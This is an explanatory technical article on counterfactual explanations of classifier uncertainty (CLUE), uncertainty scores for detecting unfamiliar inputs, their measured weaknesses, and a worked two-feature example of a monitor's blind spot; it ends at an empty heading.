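# Counterfactual explanations of model uncertainty: detecting unfamiliar inputs, and how the method can be gamed

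## Unfamiliar inputs, model uncertainty and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of uncertainty shows why a machine-learning model is unsure about an input. It is a second version of the input, as close to the original as possible and still realistic, on which the same model is confident. For a smudged handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the explanation might be the same digit with its top closed, and the difference between the two images shows which strokes made the model unsure. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations). If a model's uncertainty rises on inputs that its training did not prepare it for, that uncertainty can warn users about unfamiliar inputs, and an explanation of it might help them interpret the warning.

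Such inputs do occur in practice. On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, drove into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas, braked hard while steering away, and stopped. A remote employee then had it reverse out, and nobody was hurt (The Next Web, *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*). According to the US road-safety regulator's recall report, the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). Smoke that thick was probably rare in the training data, an inference based on Zoox's description of the incident as "the only event of this kind". Waymo had a comparable problem with freeway construction zones and ramp closures, and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June (Barmann, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, 2026).

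A standard classifier in driving software divides its probability among a fixed list of labels, so it gives one of those labels even to smoke that resembles nothing on the list. Ideally, the probabilities are spread out enough for a simple rule to detect the unfamiliar input, so that the car can slow down or ask for help. A counterfactual explanation of the uncertainty shows what change to the input would make the classifier more confident. Anyone who builds or audits a detection rule needs to know whether these explanations help to catch unfamiliar inputs, and whether someone could use the same kind of change to get an unfamiliar input past the rule.

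### Familiar, near and far

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, input comes from a different one. An unusual input can still be in-distribution. For example, a badly written 7 may be a rare case of the same handwriting that the model learned from. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, therefore distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection, since an outlier can come from a low-density region of the training distribution.

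They also distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but keep their labels, as when a classifier of natural photographs receives cartoons. In a semantic shift, a new class appears, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane and has no correct label to choose.

Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data in some respect, while far-OOD inputs are more obviously different. No standard measure separates the two, so in practice whoever assembles a benchmark decides. In experiments on the OpenOOD benchmark, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) treats CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of everyday photographs, as near-OOD for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. It treats handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and pictures of places as far-OOD.

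A model can go wrong on unfamiliar inputs because its training data doesn't cover them. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrate this with a model that learns a sine curve from points between −π and π. Inside that range, the model interpolates between training examples and predicts well. Outside it, the model extrapolates, and its predictions drift away from the curve. A well-behaved uncertainty estimate widens as the predictions drift. Images and medical records are more complicated because the training data can have gaps in the middle as well as edges, and an unfamiliar input may fall into one.

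### The uncertainty monitor and how to score it

An uncertainty monitor is a rule that flags an input x when the model's uncertainty U(x) exceeds a threshold τ:

flag x if U(x) > τ

The designer may then send flagged inputs to a person or have the system fall back on a cautious response. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, use the opposite convention, in which the score S is high on familiar inputs and x is accepted when S(x) ≥ τ. Both conventions are common, so it helps to check a score's direction before using it.

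*Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* adds several scores to a chest X-ray classifier, partly because people will eventually upload an X-ray of a limb by mistake. One score flags an image when the largest class probability falls below a threshold. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* examines a classifier with only three labels, which would have to assign one of them even to a drug eruption or a deep vein thrombosis. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, the classifier kept 94% of the test images and deferred two of its four errors, but another error had a recorded probability of 1.00 and passed every threshold. None of the test images showed a condition outside the three classes, so the result doesn't show how well the threshold would work on unfamiliar diseases.

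Researchers mostly compare detectors using two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

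Suppose a tester has 20 familiar inputs and 10 unfamiliar ones, and sets the uncertainty threshold so that 19 of the familiar inputs (95%) pass. If 3 unfamiliar inputs also pass, FPR95 is 3/10, or 30%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the fraction of all 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input in which the unfamiliar input has the higher uncertainty. If 180 pairs meet that condition, AUROC is 0.90.

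The name FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is easy to misread. In the usual convention, which *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) spells out, "positive" means in-distribution, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input accepted as familiar. Most engineers would expect the term to mean a false alarm. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the metric the opposite way, as the rate at which familiar inputs are classified as OOD. Anyone comparing figures from several papers has to read the definitions first.

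AUROC and FPR95 can also give different impressions of the same detector. *AOE* (2026) gives results for the simplest baseline, which treats the largest class probability as the model's confidence. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUROC on near-OOD images is 88.0%, which sounds respectable. But its FPR95 on the same images is 48.2%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts almost half of the unfamiliar ones. Far-OOD images are easier, with an AUROC of 90.7% and an FPR95 of 31.7%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, however, the baseline does slightly worse on far-OOD images (77.8% AUROC) than on near-OOD ones (80.3%). Near and far describe how the data sets relate to one another, and far images are not necessarily easier to detect.

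### Where the uncertainty number comes from

An ordinary neural network comes out of training with one setting of its weights, the numbers that turn an input into a prediction. Many other settings would usually have fitted the training data about as well, and away from that data they can disagree badly. A Bayesian neural network keeps track of them. It has a probability distribution over weights w, which starts from a prior p(w) and favors the settings that account well for the training data D:

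p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

For a new input x, the network's prediction is the average of what all the settings predict, each counted in proportion to its probability. For a real network nobody can compute that average exactly. The usual way out is to draw M sets of weights from the distribution, or from something close to it, and average over those. The probability of class k is then

pₖ = (1/M) Σₘ p(y = k | x, wₘ)

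Antorán and colleagues stored 300 sets of weights for their handwritten-digit classifier and 100 for their models of tabular data.

Predictive entropy measures how spread out the averaged probabilities are:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

H is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. With two classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when the split is even. In October 2025, Omnilert, software that looks for guns in school camera images, raised an alert over a Maryland student who had been eating a bag of chips. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that, according to a lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability of a firearm. Treated as a two-class prediction, 90% against 10% has an entropy of 0.325 nats, less than half the maximum, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 nats would not have flagged it.

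Total entropy mixes two things that call for different responses. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more training examples of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right weights, and more data can reduce it. To pull them apart, compute the entropy of each sampled model separately and take the mean. That is the aleatoric part. Whatever remains of the total is the epistemic part:

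Hₐ = (1/M) Σₘ H(y | x, wₘ)

Hₑ = H − Hₐ

If every sampled model splits its probability evenly between two classes, the average is also even and H is 0.693. All of this uncertainty is aleatoric, because the models all give the same even split. If half the models give one class all of their probability and the other half give it all to the other class, the average is again even and H is again 0.693, but each model's own entropy is zero, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Hₑ is never negative. It is also the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the right weights from being told the true label.

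Antorán and colleagues plotted aleatoric and epistemic entropy for a toy data set of two interlocking crescents. The aleatoric entropy was high where the classes overlapped, and the epistemic entropy grew with distance from the data. Plots like these are a large part of the argument for using uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs, an argument that Li and colleagues reject.

### Realistic inputs, counterfactuals and adversarial examples

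The data manifold is the small region of input space where realistic data lie. For example, a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and almost every combination of values looks like static. Handwritten digits occupy a tiny part of that space, and moving away from any digit in most directions leads out of the region where digits lie.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generative model that learns roughly which small part of the input space realistic inputs occupy. Its encoder compresses an input to a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Training makes the rebuilt inputs resemble the originals and keeps the codes close together with few gaps, so codes that fall between those of the training examples should also decode to something plausible. The space of codes is called the latent space. For digits, Antorán and colleagues used a latent space with 20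 dimensions, compared with 784 for the inputs. A code this short loses some information, so the rebuilt input differs somewhat from the original. The distance between the two is the reconstruction gap.

A counterfactual explanation shows how little an input would have to change for the model's output to change. For an input x, a classifier f and a distance measure, Stoica and colleagues define it as the x′ that minimizes dist(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). In the Omnilert case, this would be the smallest alteration to the picture that changed "gun" to "no gun". Matthews reports that an inspector general who looked into the incident traced the alert to the student's hand movements, together with the position of the object and the way it reflected light. A counterfactual would present that kind of finding as an altered image. It would show only how the model responds, not what causes what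 in the world. An input can also have more than one counterfactual, since several different changes may change the output. For an uncertainty counterfactual, x′ should still be close to x, but the model should be confident on x′ rather than give it a different label. CLUE searches for such an x′ in a VAE's latent space.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the model's output changes even though nothing that matters to a person has changed. Finding one is mathematically similar to finding a counterfactual, because both involve searching for a small change to the input that has a large effect on the output. But a counterfactual explanation must also be plausible and meaningful. Antorán and colleagues give the implausible example of telling a loan applicant that the bank would have said yes if their age had been −10. They also took an image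 of a digit with high predictive entropy and changed its pixels in the direction that lowered the entropy fastest. The result was a noisy image, with ink in places where digits never have any, and the network was confident about it. Such an image is useless as an explanation, but it can get past an uncertainty monitor.

### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose that a model receives inputs with two features. In the training data one class clusters around −2 on feature 1 and the other around +2, while feature 2 is always 0. The model is a logistic one without a bias term, so the probability of the right-hand class is

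p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Consider the weight vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1). They differ only in w₂, and on every training example w₂ multiplies a zero. The two therefore make identical predictions on the training data and fit it equally well. With a prior that has no preference for the sign of w₂, they are equally plausible, and each gets a weight of one half. (A real Bayesian model would spread its probability over a continuum of values for both weights. Two vectors are enough to show the effect.)

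The input (0.5, 3) has an ordinary first feature, somewhat to the right of the middle, but no training input had a second feature of 3. With weights (2, 1), the sum is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 4, which gives a probability of 0.982. With weights (2, −1), it is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 3 = −2, which gives 0.119. The average probability is 0.551, close to an even split, with an entropy of 0.688 nats. The aleatoric part is the mean of the two models' individual entropies, 0.090 and 0.365, which is 0.228. The epistemic part is the remainder, 0.688 − 0.228 = 0.460. The table compares this input with a typical training example.

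| Input | p under (2, 1) | p under (2, −1) | Average p | H | Hₐ | Hₑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), familiar | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
| (0.5, 3), unfamiliar | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.551 | 0.688 | 0.228 | 0.460 |

The column for (2, 1) has the same number twice. An ordinary network that ended training with those weights would be exactly as confident about the unfamiliar input as about a typical member of the right-hand class, so no threshold on its confidence could tell them apart. The unfamiliar input can be detected only because the weights (2, −1) give a different output for it.

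In this example, the monitor flags any input whose total entropy exceeds 0.5 nats, the cut-off that Antorán and colleagues used for their digit and credit data. It passes the familiar input, whose entropy is 0.090, and flags (0.5, 3), whose entropy is 0.688. A threshold chosen for one uncertainty score cannot simply be reused for another, because the epistemic part of that 0.688 is only 0.460, and a monitor that applied the same cut-off to the epistemic part alone would miss the input.

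## Choosing an uncertainty score and knowing what it misses

An explanation of a model's uncertainty can detect unfamiliar inputs no better than the uncertainty score it explains. If the model is confident about an unfamiliar input, the monitor lets the input through, and a method like CLUE has no uncertainty to explain. Whoever builds the monitor should therefore choose a score first and find out which unfamiliar inputs it misses.

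### The candidate scores

Softmax confidence takes the least compute of the uncertainty scores. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability is the confidence, and softmax entropy is the entropy of the same probabilities. Both scores need only a single ordinary network.

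Predictive entropy (H) uses probabilities averaged over many sampled networks. Its epistemic part, Hₑ, is also called mutual information. A designer can instead use the standard deviation of the sampled networks' probabilities, which measures disagreement more directly. In practice, this gives almost the same ranking as mutual information. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compares the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and reports values between 0.86 and 0.98. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), a deep ensemble has an AUROC of 0.663 with the standard deviation and 0.658 with mutual information. A single ordinary network gets exactly 0.5 on both, since there are no other networks to compare it with.

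A deep ensemble is a handful of ordinary networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The disagreement between their predictions is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), this disagreement captures the part of that uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, which appears to be the larger part.

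How the sampled networks are produced can matter more than the formula applied to them. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025) gave networks each input and a number for how noisy it was, then raised the noise. On a dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, predictive entropy rose clearly for ensembles and for Flipout, a method that learns a distribution over the weights. It hardly changed for methods that randomly switch off parts of one network. A monitor built on one of these last methods would respond too little to the noise, even with the right formula.

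More recent scores use the logits directly, because softmax discards their overall level. Logits of 5 and 4 give the same probabilities as logits of 1 and 0, even though only the higher pair may be typical of familiar inputs. The maximum logit keeps that difference. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) average the logits over 500 sampled networks before taking the maximum. They also propose a neighbor score, which is high when an input's averaged logits are far from those of the training examples, or about equally close to several classes.

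Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, measures how much the sampled networks differ in the logit zₘ of the predicted class, after replacing negative values with a tiny positive number:

D = (Σₘ zₘ)² / Σₘ zₘ²

If all M networks give the same logit, D equals M. If one network's logit is much larger than the others, D is close to 1, so a low D is the warning sign.

### How the scores compare

Raina and Schmah trained ordinary and Bayesian networks on small samples of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing, characters from other alphabets, Japanese characters, and letters in various fonts. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100 and pictures of house numbers, places and textures. The table gives the average AUROC over the four unfamiliar data sets, in percent.

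| Score | Network | MNIST, 500 examples | MNIST, 1,000 | MNIST, 5,000 | CIFAR-10, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | ordinary | 46.8 | 73.3 | 79.4 | 90.5 |
| Maximum logit | ordinary | 41.4 | 50.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |
| Predictive entropy | Bayesian | 85.8 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 91.2 |
| Mutual information | Bayesian | 86.7 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 68.7 |
| Maximum averaged logit | Bayesian | 89.2 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 92.6 |
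| Neighbor score | Bayesian | 90.4 | 93.8 | 96.4 | 90.9 |

When trained on 500 digits, the ordinary network's softmax entropy was worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Its AUROC on characters from other alphabets was 14.5%, so the network was usually more certain about those characters than about digits. The Bayesian network's predictive entropy scored 39 points higher on average. The gap shrank to 18.5 points with 1,000 examples and to about 16 with 5,000, so the Bayesian scores helped most when training data were scarcest. Part of the gap at 500 examples is probably due to the Bayesian network being a better classifier (92.6% accuracy against 84.2%). With 5,000 examples, the two networks were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the Bayesian scores were still well ahead. Raina and Schmah didn't test larger training sets, so their results don't show how much of the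 advantage would remain with a full-sized one.

On CIFAR-10 the advantage nearly disappears. Both kinds of network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and softmax entropy was within a point of predictive entropy. Mutual information did far worse than everything else. Raina and Schmah blame the prior, a simple bell curve around each pretrained weight, which may make the sampled networks too similar for their disagreement to be useful.

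Raina's experiments with logit disagreement fit that explanation. They used four fifths of the standard training sets, and for CIFAR-10 Raina multiplied the spread of the last layer's sampled weights by 100. Mutual information then averaged 93.0% AUROC on the same four unfamiliar data sets, against 94.1% for predictive entropy and 94.2% for logit disagreement. The network was also larger, so the wider spread may not fully explain mutual information's result. FPR95 separates the scores more clearly. On average, 43% of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar with mutual information, 37% with predictive entropy and 30% with logit disagreement.

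For a monitor with little training data, a Bayesian network or an ensemble seems worth the slower inference. In Raina and Schmah's tests, each inference took 0.03 to 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.002 to 0.03 seconds without one. Predictive entropy is a safe default, and a logit-based score is worth trying alongside it because it needs no retraining. Using mutual information requires checking that the sampled networks differ. Even the best of these scores missed almost a third of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold, and Li and colleagues argue that a better formula will not fix this.

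### Doubt about the label is not doubt about the input

A classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. A detector needs the probability that x came from a different distribution. Write p_in(x) for how common x is among familiar inputs, p_out(x) for how common it is among unfamiliar ones, and π for the share of unfamiliar inputs overall. Bayes' rule gives

P(unfamiliar | x) = π p_out(x) / (π p_out(x) + (1 − π) p_in(x))

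The label probabilities contain neither p_in(x) nor p_out(x). For a familiar input, p(y | x) is p_in(x, y) divided by p_in(x), which removes the information about how common the input is. If the input were a thousand times rarer in every class, its label probabilities would be the same.

Training makes this worse, because a network that has to tell cars from trucks needs only the features on which they differ. The task doesn't require it to learn what sets both apart from dogs, and if a dog happens to share the features that mark a truck, the network will confidently classify it as a truck. Li and colleagues don't think detecting unfamiliar inputs is hard in itself, since anyone can tell a dog from a truck. They object to using uncertainty for this purpose, because high uncertainty means only that several of the known labels seem to fit. Treating it as a sign of unfamiliarity misses some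 unfamiliar inputs and flags some familiar ones.

#### Familiar inputs that are ambiguous

Many photographs in ImageNet show more than one of its 1,000 classes, so several labels would be correct. These images count as familiar because they come from the same collection as the training data. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick them out and ran five models on them, from a small ResNet-18 to a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. The models were much more uncertain about these images than about other familiar ones. The detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside the 1,000, with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

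Familiar inputs that the model gets wrong can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examines classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. Low-confidence errors made up 93.2% of all errors on familiar inputs, and their scores overlapped with those of unfamiliar inputs. An overall AUROC can hide this overlap because most familiar inputs are easy and raise the average. A tester can reveal it by computing a separate AUROC for the familiar inputs that the model gets wrong or that people find ambiguous.

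#### Unfamiliar inputs that look certain

To show the opposite error, Li and colleagues trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and gave it pictures of dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two. Large models make the same kind of mistake. With ImageNet as the familiar data, every uncertainty score Li and colleagues tried was about as good as chance at detecting that pictures of striped textures were unfamiliar.

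They then measured how common such errors are, using 14 pretrained models and three unfamiliar data sets: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of plants and animals. Softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The FPR95 was also above 60% for entropy, the maximum logit and a related score called energy, so most of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar.

The result for text was worse. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. When Li and colleagues gave it pairs from a similar data set built from image captions, FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%. A detector that ignored its input and accepted 95% of everything would get 95%. The caption pairs use the same three labels, however, so some confidence is justified if the classifier handles them well. The shift went undetected, but whether the system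 also failed depends on whether its answers were wrong.

A score that measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because the features come from the same training as the label probabilities. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and found that the features of dogs lay almost on top of those of cats. A distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537. On ImageNet, keeping only the most useful features raised the average AUROC by more than 10 points, but picking them required examples of the unfamiliar data. Features picked for one unfamiliar data set also did worse on others.

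### Ensembles, outliers and larger models

Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies. Bayesian inference and ensembles are the most relevant to CLUE, which Antorán and colleagues designed around Bayesian networks. Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data, the distribution over weights would collapse to a point and epistemic uncertainty would be zero everywhere, even for unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment, a Bayesian last layer classified ImageNet features as airplanes, dogs or trucks. As the training set grew, the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

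The running example suggests that this argument is slightly too strong. Feature 2 is exactly 0 in every training example, so no number of such examples could favor a weight of 1 over a weight of −1, and the models would always disagree about (0.5, 3). The collapse happens only for weights that the data constrain. But few features in real data are constant. If feature 2 varied even slightly around 0, enough examples would settle its weight. The sampled models would then agree about (0.5, 3), even though a value of 3 would still be far outside the training range. So the argument holds for most practical cases, and it also explains why Raina and Schmah saw the largest Bayesian advantage with 500 examples.

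Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain on a set of example outliers. The training loss has a second term that pulls the prediction for each outlier x′ toward the uniform distribution u:

loss = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, and α sets how much the outliers count. Li and colleagues used α = 0.5, a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a collection of other photographs as the outliers. Detection improved on most data sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on inputs that look different but keep their labels, such as noisy or blurred versions of familiar pictures, so the method is a poor choice for a system that has to cope with a dirty lens.

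An explicit "none of these" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognized that bottles and cans belonged in the extra class, presumably because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice.

Scale does help detection. Across 54 pretrained models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at it. But the sharpest improvement came in models whose pretraining data included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so those images were not entirely new to them. A detector using features from the largest model that Li and colleagues examined still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, even though it was trained on labeled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images.

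### What epistemic uncertainty can separate

Defenders of uncertainty-based detection can fairly reply that a monitor doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, and that some of these scores do well on standard benchmarks. Raina reports average AUROCs of about 98% for digits and 94% for CIFAR-10. More importantly, Li and colleagues' evidence on ambiguous images concerns total uncertainty from single networks. Epistemic uncertainty is meant to distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity, because plausible models should make similar predictions for an ambiguous digit but different ones for an input unlike their training data.

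Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that no uncertainty measure is best for every purpose. They found that mutual information did best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. For abstaining on likely mistakes, they recommend a measure based on the same loss that scores the predictions. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), which used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, mutual information was again better for detecting unfamiliar images, while softmax confidence was better for catching mistakes. Average mutual information was 3.2 times as high on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones for a deep ensemble, and 3.4 times as high for the singular value ensemble, whose members agree more closely on familiar images.

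Other results go the opposite way. One is Raina and Schmah's 68.7% for mutual information on CIFAR-10. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, report another from an ensemble of five small networks trained on CIFAR-10. They mixed images of house numbers into the test set until these made up 20% of the total. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher than that of the familiar images. They then removed the most uncertain images step by step and measured accuracy on the rest. Epistemic uncertainty was the worst guide to which images to remove, behind both aleatoric uncertainty and softmax confidence.

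That ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. The networks were only about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10, so many of the images worth removing were familiar ones they had misclassified, and total uncertainty should do better on those. The overlap between house numbers and familiar images is harder to dismiss. Weak networks disagree about many familiar images too, and epistemic uncertainty is useful only when the networks mostly agree on those.

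The mutual information from M equally weighted models cannot exceed ln M, which is 1.61 nats for five models. Aldomà and colleagues point out that an input slightly outside the training data and one far outside it can therefore get similar scores. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which proposes dividing mutual information among individual classes, warns that none of these scores is a universally reliable detector.

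On balance, the reply answers half of Li and colleagues' case. If the sampled models are accurate and differ enough, using epistemic uncertainty can stop a monitor from flagging familiar inputs just because they are ambiguous. It does much less to catch unfamiliar inputs that get confident predictions, because the models may all assign high probability to the same label.

### A blind spot in the running example

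The input (4, 3) has the same second feature as (0.5, 3), which the monitor flagged. Every training example had a second feature of 0. The first feature of (4, 3) places it well to the right, beyond the center of the right-hand class. With weights (2, 1) the sum is 2 × 4 + 3 = 11, which gives a probability of 0.99998. With weights (2, −1) it is 2 × 4 − 3 = 5, which gives 0.993. The average probability is 0.997 and its entropy is 0.022 nats, far below the monitor's threshold of 0.5 nats, so the monitor doesn't flag the input. The entropy is even lower than for (2, 0), a typical training example.

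The next table adds (0, 0), a familiar input from the region where the two classes overlap. With two classes, the weighted sum is the logit, so the last two columns show the average of the two models' logits and the gap between them.

| Input | H | Hₑ | Average logit | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), familiar | 0.090 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 0), familiar but ambiguous | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
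| (0.5, 3), unfamiliar | 0.688 | 0.460 | 1 | 6 |
| (4, 3), unfamiliar | 0.022 | 0.002 | 8 | 6 |

Total entropy ranks the ambiguous familiar input, (0, 0), as the most suspicious of the four and (4, 3) as the least. Epistemic uncertainty corrects the mistake about (0, 0) but gives (4, 3) only 0.002 nats. A threshold of 0.001 would catch (4, 3) here, but only because the two models' predictions match exactly on every familiar input. Predictions in real ensembles differ at least a little on familiar inputs, so a threshold that low would flag many of them. The average logit is worse still, because it makes (4, 3) look twice as safe as the typical training example.

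Only the gap between the two models' logits is the same for both unfamiliar inputs. It is 6 for each, because it depends only on the second feature. At (0.5, 3) the logits have opposite signs, so the models choose different labels. At (4, 3) both logits are so large that, after softmax, the probabilities differ only in the third decimal place. Raina's logit disagreement D preserves much of the difference, falling from 2 for both familiar inputs to 1.75 for (4, 3) and about 1 for (0.5, 3). This is a good argument for including a logit-based score, but it depends on having sampled two models with different second weights.

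The entropy is also low further from the training data. At (8, 6), twice as far out in the same direction, the logits are 22 and 10 and the entropy is below 0.001 nats. *Not Just How Much, But Where* mentions similar overconfidence in ReLU classifiers, a very common design whose output is made up of linear pieces. Along a straight line that leaves the data, such a network eventually stays on a single piece, and its logits can keep growing.

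CLUE does not address this blind spot. Antorán and colleagues applied it to inputs above the uncertainty threshold, so (4, 3) would be neither flagged nor explained, and a reviewer who looked only at explained inputs would never see it. This can happen without an attack, though someone can also cause it by deliberately lowering an input's uncertainty. To find such cases, an auditor has to check some of the inputs that the monitor accepts, or add a score that depends on the input itself and not on its label. Aldomà and colleagues argue for adding such a score, and weighting their ensemble's predictions by the true density of the inputs improved its ranking substantially. However, that density is not available to any deployed system, and the generative models that estimate it can also score unfamiliar inputs as familiar.

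## Generating a counterfactual that lowers uncertainty

The monitor in the running example flags (0.5, 3), and a reviewer will want to know what makes the model unsure about it. An uncertainty counterfactual can help show this. Finding an input that makes the model confident is easy, so most of CLUE's design is aimed at keeping the search among realistic inputs.

### What goes wrong with a plain gradient step

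The gradient of the entropy, ∇H, is the rate at which entropy rises as each feature of the input grows. Subtracting a multiple of it from the input is the most direct way to make the model more confident:

x′ = x₀ − η ∇H(x₀)

Here x₀ is the original input and η sets the size of the step. Antorán and colleagues used this step as a baseline in their 2020 experiments. It produced the noisy digit described earlier because the formula doesn't depend on what digits look like. On the uncertain MNIST test images, the plain step removed almost as much entropy as CLUE on average (0.60 nats against 0.63), but its images were much further from the nearest training image (6.9 against 4.4).

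The same thing happens with two features. At (0.5, 3) the entropy gradient is about (−0.025, 0.009), so entropy falls fastest toward the right and slightly downward. A step of length 3 in that direction ends near (3.33, 1.99), where the entropy is 0.030 nats. The model is more confident there than on (2, 0), a typical training example, even though the second feature is still about 2 and is always 0 in the training data.

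### How CLUE searches

CLUE avoids this by changing the input's code in the latent space of a VAE. Every candidate comes out of the decoder, so it should look realistic. The search goes as follows:

1. Encode the original input x₀ to get a starting code z₀.
2. Decode the current code z into a candidate input g(z).
3. Run the classifier on the candidate and compute its uncertainty.
4. Add the weighted distance between the candidate and x₀.
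5. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to z, and move z a short way in the direction that lowers the total.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the total stops falling, then decode the last code. The result is the counterfactual.

The total that the search minimizes is

L(z) = H(g(z)) + λ_x d_x(g(z), x₀) + λ_y d_y(f(g(z)), f(x₀))

where f gives the classifier's predicted probabilities.

The first term is the uncertainty, which can be any measure that has a gradient, such as predictive entropy for a classifier or the standard deviation of the prediction for a regression model. The gradient has to pass back through both the classifier and the decoder, so CLUE needs access to the internals of both. An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can't run it in this form.

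The second term keeps the counterfactual close to the original. Antorán and colleagues take d_x to be the sum of the absolute changes in all features. This distance tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to read, whereas a squared distance would favor spreading a change thinly over many features. For tabular data, they scale each continuous feature to have a standard deviation of 1. Switching a categorical feature, such as the type of criminal charge, then adds as much to the distance as moving a continuous one by two standard deviations. Someone who knows the data would have to judge whether those two changes are equally large.

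The weight λ_x sets how much distance from the original input counts relative to uncertainty. If it is too small, the search moves toward an input that the model is confident about but that has little to do with the original, and if it is too large, the input hardly changes. Antorán and colleagues chose λ_x separately for each data set to make the uncertainty and distance terms similar in size. Because d_x adds up changes over all features, the right value depends on the number of features. They used 25 divided by the number of pixels for MNIST, or about 0.03, and 3 divided by the number of features for their credit data, or about 0.13.

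The third term keeps the classifier's prediction close to the original one. For classification, d_y is the cross-entropy between the two predictions. Antorán and colleagues set λ_y to 0 in their main experiments, so the counterfactual could belong to any class. Raising λ_y made the predicted class change less often. On three of their data sets, a small positive value helped CLUE remove more uncertainty, but large values generally removed less, as expected, because the term favors staying near the original, uncertain prediction. For a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs, λ_y = 0 is the natural setting, since there is no reason to trust the original label.

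#### Where the search starts and stops

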